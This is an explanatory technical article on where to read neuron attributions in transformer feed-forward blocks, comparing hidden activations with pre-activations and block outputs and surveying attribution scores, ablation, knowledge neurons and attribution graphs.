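# Where to read neuron attributions in transformer feed-forward blocks: nonlinear activations or linear projections

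## The feed-forward block and the points at which it can be read

Neuron attribution means scoring the individual units of a neural network by how much each contributed to a particular output. Researchers use it to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Most large language models are transformers, and most of a transformer's weights are usually in its feed-forward blocks, also known as MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). A feed-forward block computes several vectors in sequence as it transforms its input into its output. Researchers can score the coordinates of any of these vectors, and the scores depend on which vector they choose.

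### What the block computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. Both blocks add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum after layer $i$ as

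$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward block. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into logits, one number for each entry in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that entry more probable as the next token.

The plain form of the feed-forward block has three steps:

$$z = W_{\text{in}}x + b, \qquad h = \varphi(z), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}h.$$

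Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token, after a normalisation step. The input projection $W_{\text{in}}$ maps $x$ to a much wider vector $z$, whose entries are the pre-activations. The nonlinearity $\varphi$ is applied to each entry of $z$ separately to give the hidden activations $h$. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The output projection $W_{\text{out}}$ maps $h$ back to the width of the residual stream. Without $\varphi$, the two projections would reduce to a single matrix, and the block could compute only a linear function of $x$. Some models add a second bias after the output projection, but it is the same for every input and isn't tied to any particular unit.

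A hidden unit is one coordinate of the wide vector between the two projections. Unit $i$ has its own row of input weights, which determines $z_i$, and its own column of output weights $w_i$. The block output is a sum over units:

$$m = \sum_i h_i w_i.$$

Each hidden unit therefore adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the unit's activation on the current token. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, call this fixed vector the unit's value vector.

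Many current models use a gated block instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single input projection with two, and multiplied their outputs together after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. The variant that caught on, SwiGLU, works like this:

$$g = W_{\text{gate}}x, \qquad u = W_{\text{up}}x, \qquad h = \text{SiLU}(g)\odot u, \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}h.$$

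The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\text{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A hidden unit now has two linear inputs, a gate value $g_i$ and an up value $u_i$. If $g_i = 2$ and $u_i = -0.5$, then $\text{SiLU}(g_i)$ is about 1.76 and the hidden activation $\text{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$ is about −0.88. So a hidden activation can be strongly negative in a gated block, unlike in a ReLU block, where it is never below 0.

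The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer compensated by making the gated blocks narrower, with 2,048 hidden units instead of the plain blocks' 3,072. At equal size and computation, the held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *Prox* (2026), a paper on skipping unneeded hidden units to save computation, describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated variant and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples.

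Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, is the main test model of Arora and colleagues and a convenient reference for sizes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for the 8B model, with a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and 14,336 hidden units per block. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives the same sizes for Llama 3.1 8B and shows no biases in the feed-forward blocks. The model therefore has 458,752 hidden units per token. Each block has three projections of about 59 million weights each, so the feed-forward blocks hold roughly 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and 53,248 hidden units per block, or about 6.7 million hidden units per token.

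### The candidate reading points

A reading point is the vector whose coordinates receive attribution scores. The widths below are for Llama 3.1 8B, except in the row for the plain block, which uses the smallest GPT-2 model.

| Reading point | Width | Operation just before | Operation just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation $z$ (plain block) | 3,072 | input projection | nonlinearity |
| Gate value $g$ (gated block) | 14,336 | gate projection | SiLU |
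| Up value $u$ (gated block) | 14,336 | up projection | multiplication by $\text{SiLU}(g)$ |
| Hidden activation $h$ | 14,336 | nonlinearity, or the product of the two branches | output (down) projection |
| Block output $m$ | 4,096 | output (down) projection | addition to the residual stream |

The phrase "reading at a linear layer" can refer to more than one row of this table, because in code a linear layer is a module with an input and an output. The down projection's input is the hidden activation $h$, with 14,336 coordinates, and its output is the block output $m$, with 4,096, so attributing "at the down projection" may mean attributing to either vector. Attributing "at the gate projection" could likewise mean attributing to its input, the normalised residual stream, or to its output, the gate values. Captum's *Layer Attribution* explains that users of Captum, an attribution library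 for PyTorch models, choose between input and output with a flag named `attribute_to_layer_input`, and that the scores have the same size as the one they choose.

"Reading at the activation function" has a similar problem in gated blocks. The SiLU module outputs $\text{SiLU}(g)$, which must still be multiplied by $u$ to give the hidden activation. Papers also differ in what they call $h$. *Prox* uses $h$ for $\text{SiLU}(g)$ and $s$ for the product, whereas Arora and colleagues use $h$ for the vector that enters the down projection.

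The word "neuron" is used even more loosely. Chen and colleagues note that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation, and they use it for the entries of the vector before the down projection. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a study of units that affect the prediction of rare words, makes the equivalent choice in plain blocks by defining neurons as the entries of $\varphi(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$. But *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 4,096 neurons per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, which is the width of the residual stream. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work that compared neurons with learned features took its neurons from the block output. Two papers can therefore both report on "the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B" without having a single unit in common, a confusion that the term "hidden unit" avoids.

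### What the libraries call these vectors

Most researchers access these vectors through one of two libraries. Hugging Face Transformers supplies models as nested PyTorch modules. TransformerLens wraps such models for interpretability work and adds named hooks inside them. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook as a marked position in the model where the user's function can record, modify or replace the vector passing through.

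| Vector | TransformerLens (inside `blocks.{i}.mlp`) | Hugging Face, Llama | Hugging Face, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | `hook_pre` | – | output of `c_fc` |
| $g$ | `hook_pre` | output of `gate_proj` | – |
| $u$ | `hook_pre_linear` | output of `up_proj` | – |
| $h$ | `hook_post` | input of `down_proj` | input of `c_proj` |
| $m$ | `hook_out` | output of `down_proj` | output of `c_proj` |

kshirol-dev's *The Feed-Forward Network* lists the full paths of the Llama modules, such as `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj`, with their matrix shapes. PyTorch's *FeedForward* documents the same three projection names in the torchtune library. For GPT-2, Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)* gives the names `c_fc` and `c_proj`. In a gated block, none of the Hugging Face modules in the table outputs $h$, so a user who wants $h$ has to take the input of the down projection. A PyTorch forward hook on that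 module receives both its input and its output, so using the wrong variable in the hook function returns 4,096 output coordinates instead of 14,336 hidden units.

In TransformerLens, `hook_pre` refers to different values in plain and gated blocks. In a plain block it is the output of the only input projection, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mlp module*. For gated blocks, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module* uses the name for the gate value alone and puts the up value under `hook_pre_linear`. A script that collects pre-activations from GPT-2 through `hook_pre` will collect only one of each unit's two linear inputs from Llama. According to the gated-block page, the inner hooks also fire only in a compatibility mode with processed weights. Otherwise the library runs the whole block as a single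 call, and the user sees only its input and output.

The width of a stored vector helps identify where it was read, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the expected shapes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector with a last dimension of 4,096 cannot come from any reading point between the projections. $g$, $u$ and $h$ all have a last dimension of 14,336, so only the reading point's name can distinguish them.

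### Scores, interventions and circuits

An attribution score estimates how much a unit contributed to the model's output, which researchers usually reduce to one number, the metric. In a standard test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues give the model a phrase such as "The parents" and use the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as the metric. A unit's contribution is always relative to a baseline value for that unit, which is either zero or its value on a contrasting input such as "The parent".

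The simplest common score is gradient times activation. The gradient of the metric $y$ with respect to a unit's value $v$ is the rate at which $y$ changes when $v$ changes slightly and the model recomputes everything downstream. With baseline $v_0$, the score is

$$(v - v_0)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial v},$$

which reduces to the product of activation and gradient when $v_0 = 0$. DEEL's *Gradient ⊙ Input* traces the method to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who applied it to the inputs of a network. For internal layers, Captum implements it as the element-wise product of gradient and activation.

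The choice of baseline can determine whether a unit receives a nonzero score. Suppose a hidden unit has activation 2.0 on "The parents" and the gradient there is 0.3. Its score against a zero baseline is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. If its activation on "The parent" is 0.5, its score with that activation as the baseline is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. Suppose a second unit has activation 0 on "The parents", activation 1.0 on "The parent", and a gradient of −0.4. Its score against a zero baseline is 0, whatever its gradient, but its score against "The parent" is (0 − 1.0) × (−0.4) = 0.4, because the unit would have pushed the prediction towards "is" and its inactivity helps "are".

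More elaborate methods, such as integrated gradients, conductance and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, with its one-pass variant RelP), differ mainly in what they use instead of this single gradient.

A gradient describes small changes, and the later layers of a model are not linear, so the score of 0.6 is only an estimate of what the unit does. To measure the effect, researchers intervene: they overwrite the unit's value, run the rest of the model and see how the metric moves. Zero ablation overwrites the value with zero. This is simple, but it can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a dataset instead. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the last feed-forward block, mean ablation of hidden unit $i$ changes the final hidden state $x$ to

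$$\tilde{x} = x + (\bar{h}_i - h_i)\,w_i,$$

where $\bar{h}_i$ is the average activation. The whole intervention is a shift along the unit's output direction.

Patching overwrites the value with one from another run. Usually the other run has a different prompt, and the researcher checks how far the patched value restores or destroys the behaviour. Chen and colleagues instead patched between two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without. They copied the activations of about 20,000 hidden units, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total depending on the model, from the safety-trained version into the other. This recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance on their safety measure, while patching the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer had no effect.

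Interventions give better evidence than attribution, but they are slow. Testing every hidden unit of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, at one token of one prompt, takes 458,752 runs. Gradient times activation scores all of them with one forward and one backward pass. Researchers therefore tend to use attribution to select candidate units and interventions to test them.

This procedure usually yields a circuit, a small set of units and the connections between them that is supposed to produce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues rank units by score and keep the top $k$, treating the same unit at two token positions as two separate nodes. They then mean-ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the metric is preserved. Smaller circuits that pass this check are easier for a person to study, so the choice of reading point matters in practice.

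Each unit's value in the hidden activation $h$ is computed only from that unit's own linear inputs, $z$ or $g$ and $u$. Hidden unit 7,000 is therefore the same unit before and after the nonlinearity, but its value and gradient differ. How does its score change if it is read before the nonlinearity instead of after it? The output projection then multiplies $h$ by a full matrix to produce $m$, so each of the 4,096 coordinates of $m$ is a weighted sum over all 14,336 hidden units. If scores are read at $m$ instead of $h$, what do they measure, and do the circuits stay small?

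## The case for reading at the activations

Researchers who score hidden units at their activations $h$ usually give an architectural reason: the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so the computation depends on those particular coordinates. The computation doesn't depend in the same way on the coordinates of the block output $m$ or the residual stream.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call a set of coordinates a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as a ReLU, encourages features to align with it. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They say that the hidden activations have a privileged basis, but the block output and the residual stream do not. In their view, it doesn't really make sense to look for "neurons" in the residual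 stream.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied hidden units for this reason. They expected them to be more likely than residual-stream coordinates to represent meaningful features. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis may explain why their circuits were much smaller at $h$ than at $m$. Chen and colleagues instead justify reading at $h$ by citing earlier studies that found interpretable features there.

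### The rotation argument

Suppose one linear map produces a vector $v$ and another linear map reads it, so that $v = Ax$ and $y = Bv$. Let $R$ be a rotation, which turns the space without stretching it and which its transpose $R^\top$ reverses. Now replace $A$ with $RA$ and $B$ with $BR^\top$:

$$(BR^\top)(RA)x = BAx = y.$$

The new model gives the same output as the original on every input, but its middle vector is $Rv$ instead of $v$. Since this works for any rotation $R$, the architecture gives no reason to expect a feature to lie along a single coordinate of $v$ rather than in a direction that combines several.

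Attribution scores at $v$ inherit this arbitrariness. Suppose $v = (2, 1)$ and the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$ is $(1, 0)$. Gradient times activation gives the two coordinates scores of 2 and 0. A 45-degree rotation is the matrix

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The change of basis turns $v$ into about $(0.71, 2.12)$ and the gradient into about $(0.71, 0.71)$, so the scores become 0.5 and 1.5. The total is still 2, but the second coordinate now ranks first. The two models compute the same function, but a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring coordinate would keep a different one in each.

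The architecture gives the residual stream no preferred coordinates, because every block reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a language model with 200 million parameters. The normalisation step before each block can depend slightly on the choice of coordinates, so they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, without reducing performance. They then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. They also trained a model with a different random rotation at every read and write, and it performed as well as an ordinary one. Some residual coordinates do stand out in ordinary trained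 models, probably because of the optimiser, but the model's performance doesn't depend on this.

When a nonlinearity $\varphi$ acts on each unit separately, the output projection cannot generally undo a rotation $R$ of the pre-activations $z$, because $\varphi(Rz)$ and $R\varphi(z)$ differ. A permutation $P$ only reorders the units, so $\varphi(Pz) = P\varphi(z)$ and the output projection can restore the original order.

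Two ReLU units are enough to show this. Let $z = (1, -1)$, so that $\text{ReLU}(z) = (1, 0)$. If we swap the units first, $z$ becomes $(-1, 1)$, the ReLU gives $(0, 1)$, and swapping back gives $(1, 0)$, as before. If we instead rotate by 45 degrees, $z$ becomes $(1.41, 0)$. The ReLU doesn't change this vector because it has no negative entry, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The second unit's value is now −1 instead of 0.

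A valid change of coordinates has to preserve the output on every input, and the rotation fails on $(1, -1)$. It does preserve the output on some inputs. With $z = (2, 1)$, all entries are positive before and after the rotation, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and rotating back recovers the correct answer.

Besides reordering the units, we can rescale a ReLU unit without changing the block's output, for example by doubling its input weights and bias and halving its output column. This doubles the unit's activation and halves its gradient, so gradient times activation stays the same. The size of an activation alone is therefore partly arbitrary, and rankings based on it perform badly in the experiments below.

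### Which vectors have fixed coordinates

The pre-activation $z$ has meaningful coordinates even though a linear layer produces it. We could multiply a rotation into $W_{\text{in}}$, but the next operation is the nonlinearity, which can't reverse the rotation. Elhage and colleagues' table of variables doesn't include $z$, but their argument applies to it as well as to $h$.

A vector's coordinates are arbitrary only if the operation before it can introduce a rotation and the operation after it can reverse that rotation.

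| Vector | Can the operation before introduce a rotation? | Can the operation after reverse it? | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation $z$ | yes, in $W_{\text{in}}$ | no, the nonlinearity follows | fixed |
| Gate value $g$ | yes, in $W_{\text{gate}}$ | no, SiLU follows | fixed |
| Up value $u$ | yes, in $W_{\text{up}}$ | no, unit-by-unit multiplication follows | fixed |
| Hidden activation $h$ | no | yes, in the output projection | fixed |
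| Block output $m$ | yes, in the output projection | yes, if the whole residual stream rotates too | arbitrary |

The up value $u$ does not pass through a nonlinear function of its own, but its coordinates are still fixed because the block multiplies each $u_i$ only by its own unit's gate, $\text{SiLU}(g_i)$.

A module's name therefore doesn't indicate whether its output has fixed coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, `gate_proj` and `down_proj` are both linear layers, but only the output of `gate_proj` has them.

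So the rotation argument supports $h$ over $m$, but not over $z$. The usual reason for preferring $h$ to $z$ comes from a description of the feed-forward block as a memory.

### The key-value view

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a feed-forward block works like a store of keys and values. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, write the view for a plain block. The block output is still the sum of the units' value vectors $w_i$, each scaled by its activation $h_i$. Without biases, the activation is

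$$h_i = \varphi(k_i \cdot x),$$

where the key $k_i$ is unit $i$'s row of input weights. The inner product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the input matches the key, and the nonlinearity turns the match into the coefficient of $w_i$. Each unit thus detects something with its row and writes something with its column.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, compare this with attention, which also matches a query against keys and uses the results to weight a sum of value vectors. The two differ mainly in how they set the weights. Attention uses a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, whereas a feed-forward block computes each weight $h_i$ independently.

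On this view, $h_i$ is the natural quantity to score because it is how much of $w_i$ the unit writes. The pre-activation measures only how well the unit matches its input. Two ReLU units with pre-activations of −3 and −0.1 match their inputs to different degrees, but neither writes anything.

Voita and colleagues examined both sides of the hidden units in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each unit was active, meaning nonzero. In the earlier layers they found many token detectors, which are units that respond to a group of at most five tokens. A detector is active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurs, and the group accounts for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model has 5,351 detectors, most of which respond to variants of a single word.

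They then compared each detector's value vector with the vocabulary to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. The vectors promote plausible next tokens, as Geva and colleagues' work had suggested. More surprisingly, over 80% of them also point away from the tokens that trigger the unit, so the unit helps remove the current word from the residual stream.

Geva and colleagues also made the empirical claim that keys correspond to patterns in text and values to distributions over the vocabulary. Voita and colleagues object that some hidden units respond to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such units together cover every position. The formula above still holds for these units because it is only algebra, but their keys don't match patterns in text.

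### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues made an early attempt to score hidden units on this view. They worked with BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, and looked for the units behind individual facts. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, a prompt would be "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They scored each hidden unit at the blank by integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point:

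$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar h_i)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\bar h_i$ is the unit's actual activation, and $P(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the unit takes the given value. Only unit $i$ varies, so the exact integral equals $P(\bar h_i) - P(0)$, the probability lost by zeroing that unit alone. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

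For each prompt, they kept the units that scored more than a fifth of the top score. A unit that helps with grammar or with one particular word can pass this filter, so they phrased each fact in several ways, about nine on average, and kept only the units that passed for most of the phrasings. The final sets averaged 4.13 hidden units per fact. This average is weak evidence about how BERT stores facts, because they adjusted the required share of phrasings until the average fell between two and five.

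As a baseline they ranked units by activation alone and applied the same filters, which left 3.96 units per fact. They then compared the two selections:

| Test | Integrated gradients | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the correct answer's probability after zeroing the units | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling their activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Units shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
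| Units shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The baseline mostly selects units that are active regardless of the sentence. Their average activation was 2.47 on web sentences that mention both entities in a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 2.24 on random sentences. For the units that integrated gradients selected, the averages were 0.485 and −0.018.

Dai and colleagues also changed facts by editing the value vectors directly. They subtracted the old answer's word embedding from the selected vectors and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited the same number of random units.

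These are large effects for about four of BERT's 36,864 units. But zeroing those units still leaves the correct answer with roughly 70% of its original probability on average, and most of the edits failed, so the selected units contribute to the fact but don't contain all of it.

### Scoring the vector that a unit writes

Yu and Ananiadou wanted a cheaper score that would work on larger models. Theirs needs no gradients. They take the vector $h_i w_i$ that a unit writes and measure how much it raises the log-probability of the correct token $t$:

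$$\text{Imp}_i = \log p(t \mid x + h_i w_i) - \log p(t \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream entering the block, before normalisation. Both probabilities come from converting the vectors directly into logits, skipping any later layers.

The score depends on $x$ as well as on the unit, because a token's probability depends on the logits of all its competitors. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, giving the first token a probability of 0.03. A unit that adds (3, 1, 1, 1) raises this probability to 0.20. Adding (6, 4, 4, 4) has the same effect, although it increases the first token's logit by twice as much. If the first unit's activation doubles, it adds (6, 2, 2, 2), and the probability rises to 0.64.

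They compared this score with seven others on 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. The correct answer to each was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. For each sentence, they zeroed the parameters of the ten hidden units that a method ranked highest and measured the probability of the correct answer. A better method should produce a lower probability.

| Score used to choose ten units | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
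|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from the written vector alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Size of activation, divided by the answer's rank in the value vector | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank in the value vector | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation times length of value vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
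| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing the ten most active units makes the correct answer slightly more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of those units support competing answers. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' baseline. The activation measures how much of its vector a unit writes, but a useful score must also account for that vector's effect on the output.

The best three methods are fairly close, especially on GPT2-large. Yu and Ananiadou explain the advantage of log-probability over probability by following both along a straight line from the first layer's input to the final vector. Log-probability rises steadily over the first two-thirds of the line, while probability rises mostly in the last third. Scores based on probability therefore favour the last few layers. In Llama-7B they select units from layers 23 to 31, whereas scores based on log-probability also select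 units from as early as layer 17. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their method with gradient-based ones, so the table doesn't show whether it would beat integrated gradients.

The score ignores a unit's effects through later layers, so it can miss an early unit that matters only because it activates a later one. Yu and Ananiadou call the later units value neurons and search separately for the units that activate them, which they call query neurons. A query neuron scores highly if the vector it writes has a large inner product with a value neuron's key. Yu and Ananiadou extend the idea to comparable units they define in attention blocks.

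Zeroing the top 100 hidden units and the top 200 attention units for each sentence reduced the correct answer's probability by more than 99% in both models. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the earlier feed-forward blocks reduced it by about 95%. Zeroing random sets of the same sizes reduced it by about 1% or less.

These numbers come from units chosen separately for each sentence, and the chosen units differ quite a bit between sentences. In Llama-7B, an average of only 42 units per type of knowledge were among the top 300 value neurons in more than half of the sentences. The search for query neurons also relies on each unit having a single key. But Llama-7B has gated blocks, in which two rows of weights determine $h_i$, and Yu and Ananiadou's equations leave out the second row.

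### What a privileged basis does not guarantee

A privileged basis gives features a reason to align with hidden units, but it doesn't force them to. Suppose one direction $a$ in the residual stream favours plural verbs, another direction $b$ favours the past tense, and two hidden units have the value vectors $w_1 = a + b$ and $w_2 = a - b$. Together they write

$$h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 = (h_1 + h_2)\,a + (h_1 - h_2)\,b.$$

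The sum of the two activations determines how strongly the units push the output towards the plural, and their difference determines how strongly they push it towards the past tense. The nonlinearity still fixes the coordinates, so each unit has a definite attribution score, but neither unit represents number or tense by itself.

Elhage and colleagues found most hidden units hard to interpret. The exceptions were units about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. They had reasons to expect more interpretable units. Besides the nonlinearity, they pointed out that the hidden vector is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, which leaves more room for each feature to have its own unit. Information can also bypass the block along the residual stream, so the hidden units don't have to carry everything. In a comment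 added in February 2023, Chris Olah, a co-author, cited further evidence that the typical hidden unit in a language model is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features in a layer than the layer has units.

Voita and colleagues' results also depend on depth. They found token detectors in the first half of the OPT models, and suggest that later layers handle too many fine-grained concepts to give each its own unit. But Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, and Yu and Ananiadou found their value neurons in the later layers of both models. So the units that affect an answer most directly are in the layers where dedicated units seem to be rarer.

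Many of these late units do produce recognisable output. One value neuron in layer 29 of GPT2-large promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and other country names. Yu and Ananiadou found that most value neurons have value vectors related to the predicted tokens, but they could interpret only a few of the query neurons that activate them.

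## The case for reading at the linear projections

The hidden activation $h$ measures how much a unit writes. A researcher can read one step earlier, at the pre-activation $z$, to study why the unit wrote that much, or one step later, at the block output $m$, to compare whole blocks. Both $z$ and $m$ are outputs of linear projections. A linear projection maps a sum of inputs to the sum of their separate outputs, so its output can be split exactly into the contributions of its inputs.

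### Splitting a pre-activation

The residual stream that reaches a block is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write each part of this sum as a fixed vector $u_s$ times a number $c_s$. For an earlier hidden unit, $u_s$ is its value vector and $c_s$ is its hidden activation. Attention outputs break down similarly, with one fixed vector for each column of the attention block's output matrix. For the token embedding, $c_s$ is always 1. The pre-activation of hidden unit $i$ is then

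$$z_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s c_s\,(k_i \cdot u_s) + b_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the unit's row of input weights and $N$ is the number by which the normalisation step divides the residual stream. The other parts of that step are linear, so Knittel and Pfister fold them into the vectors and weights.

Suppose a ReLU unit has no bias and receives three contributions: 1.0 from the token embedding, 1.0 from an attention output and −1.5 from an earlier hidden unit. They sum to $z = 0.5$, so $h = 0.5$. The table gives the effect of removing each contribution with $N$ fixed.

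| Component | Contribution to $z$ | $z$ without it | $h$ without it | Fall in $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attention output | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Earlier hidden unit | −1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

Each component contributes a fixed amount to $z$, regardless of the others, and these contributions sum to $z$. By contrast, the drops in $h$ from removing each of the three components separately sum to −0.5, although $h$ is +0.5. Integrated gradients can divide $h$ into shares with the right total, but the shares depend on the baseline and the path from it.

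The split at $z$ is exact only if $N$ is held fixed. $N$ is roughly the overall size of the residual stream, so removing any component changes $N$ and rescales all the other contributions. The usual solution is to treat $N$ from the original run as a constant. The contributions then add up to the true $z$ on that input, but they only approximate the effect of removing a component.

The formula multiplies the hidden activations $h$ of earlier units by fixed numbers to get the pre-activation $z$ of a later one. Tracing a chain of units therefore requires reading both $h$, each unit's output, and $z$, its input.

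Reading at $z$ also preserves distinctions that the nonlinearity compresses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a GELU unit with an average pre-activation of −2.0. Its highest values are around 3.5 to 3.9 and occur on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Its lowest are around −7 and occur mostly on "is" and "are". GELU turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically zero, so at $h$ the unit seems to detect only speech verbs, and its strong negative response to "is" and "are" is almost invisible.

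Negative pre-activations can also matter to the model. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports units that give similar inputs very different negative values, often for determiners and prepositions. Zeroing only the negative pre-activations of a small group of these units disrupted the model's grammar, while control interventions left it largely intact. This effect still has to pass through $h$, so it couldn't exist in a ReLU block.

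### Tracing what activates a unit

Attribution graphs are the most developed use of the exact split. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use them in *Circuit Tracing* to map the steps a model takes to reach an output on a particular prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. Its units, called features, are rarely active, and many have a recognisable meaning. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones.

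An edge in the graph runs from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, and its weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

A source contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to the target's pre-activation, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the rate at which the pre-activation changes with $a_s$ when attention patterns and normalisation are fixed. If $a_s = 3$ and $w_{s\to t} = 0.4$, the source contributes 1.2. The edges end at the pre-activation because, with attention patterns and normalisation fixed, every step up to that point is linear, and a feature's incoming edges sum to its pre-activation.

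The features use a nonlinearity called JumpReLU, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. An active feature's activation therefore equals its pre-activation, and the edges account for all of it. Hidden units with GELU or SiLU don't have this property. Ameisen and colleagues say researchers could build the same graphs from the model's own neurons, but the edges would then account for only the input to each neuron's nonlinearity.

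The exactness also depends on fixing the attention weights, because an attention head's output is a weighted average over tokens and is linear only when those weights are fixed. The graph therefore shows how information moves from one token to another, but not why a head attended to a particular token. In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through the attention patterns.

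The transcoder is imperfect too. In an 18-layer test model, the largest one reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. To make the sums match the original model on a given prompt, the graph includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder misses. These nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph counts their contribution to a pre-activation but does not explain it.

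Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had earlier built circuits from transcoders that each replace a single block, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The edge between two features at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its write vector and the later feature's read vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once and learn something about the connection on every input.

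The same calculation with token embeddings lists the tokens that most directly activate a feature. For one feature in the smallest GPT-2 model, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for European, mainly Polish, surnames.

Dot products with input weights also work for ordinary hidden units. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied hidden units that promote one particular next word, and asked which attention heads activate them. They scored each head by the dot product of its output with the unit's input weights. They left out the division by $N$, which doesn't change the ranking of heads because $N$ is the same for every head at a given token.

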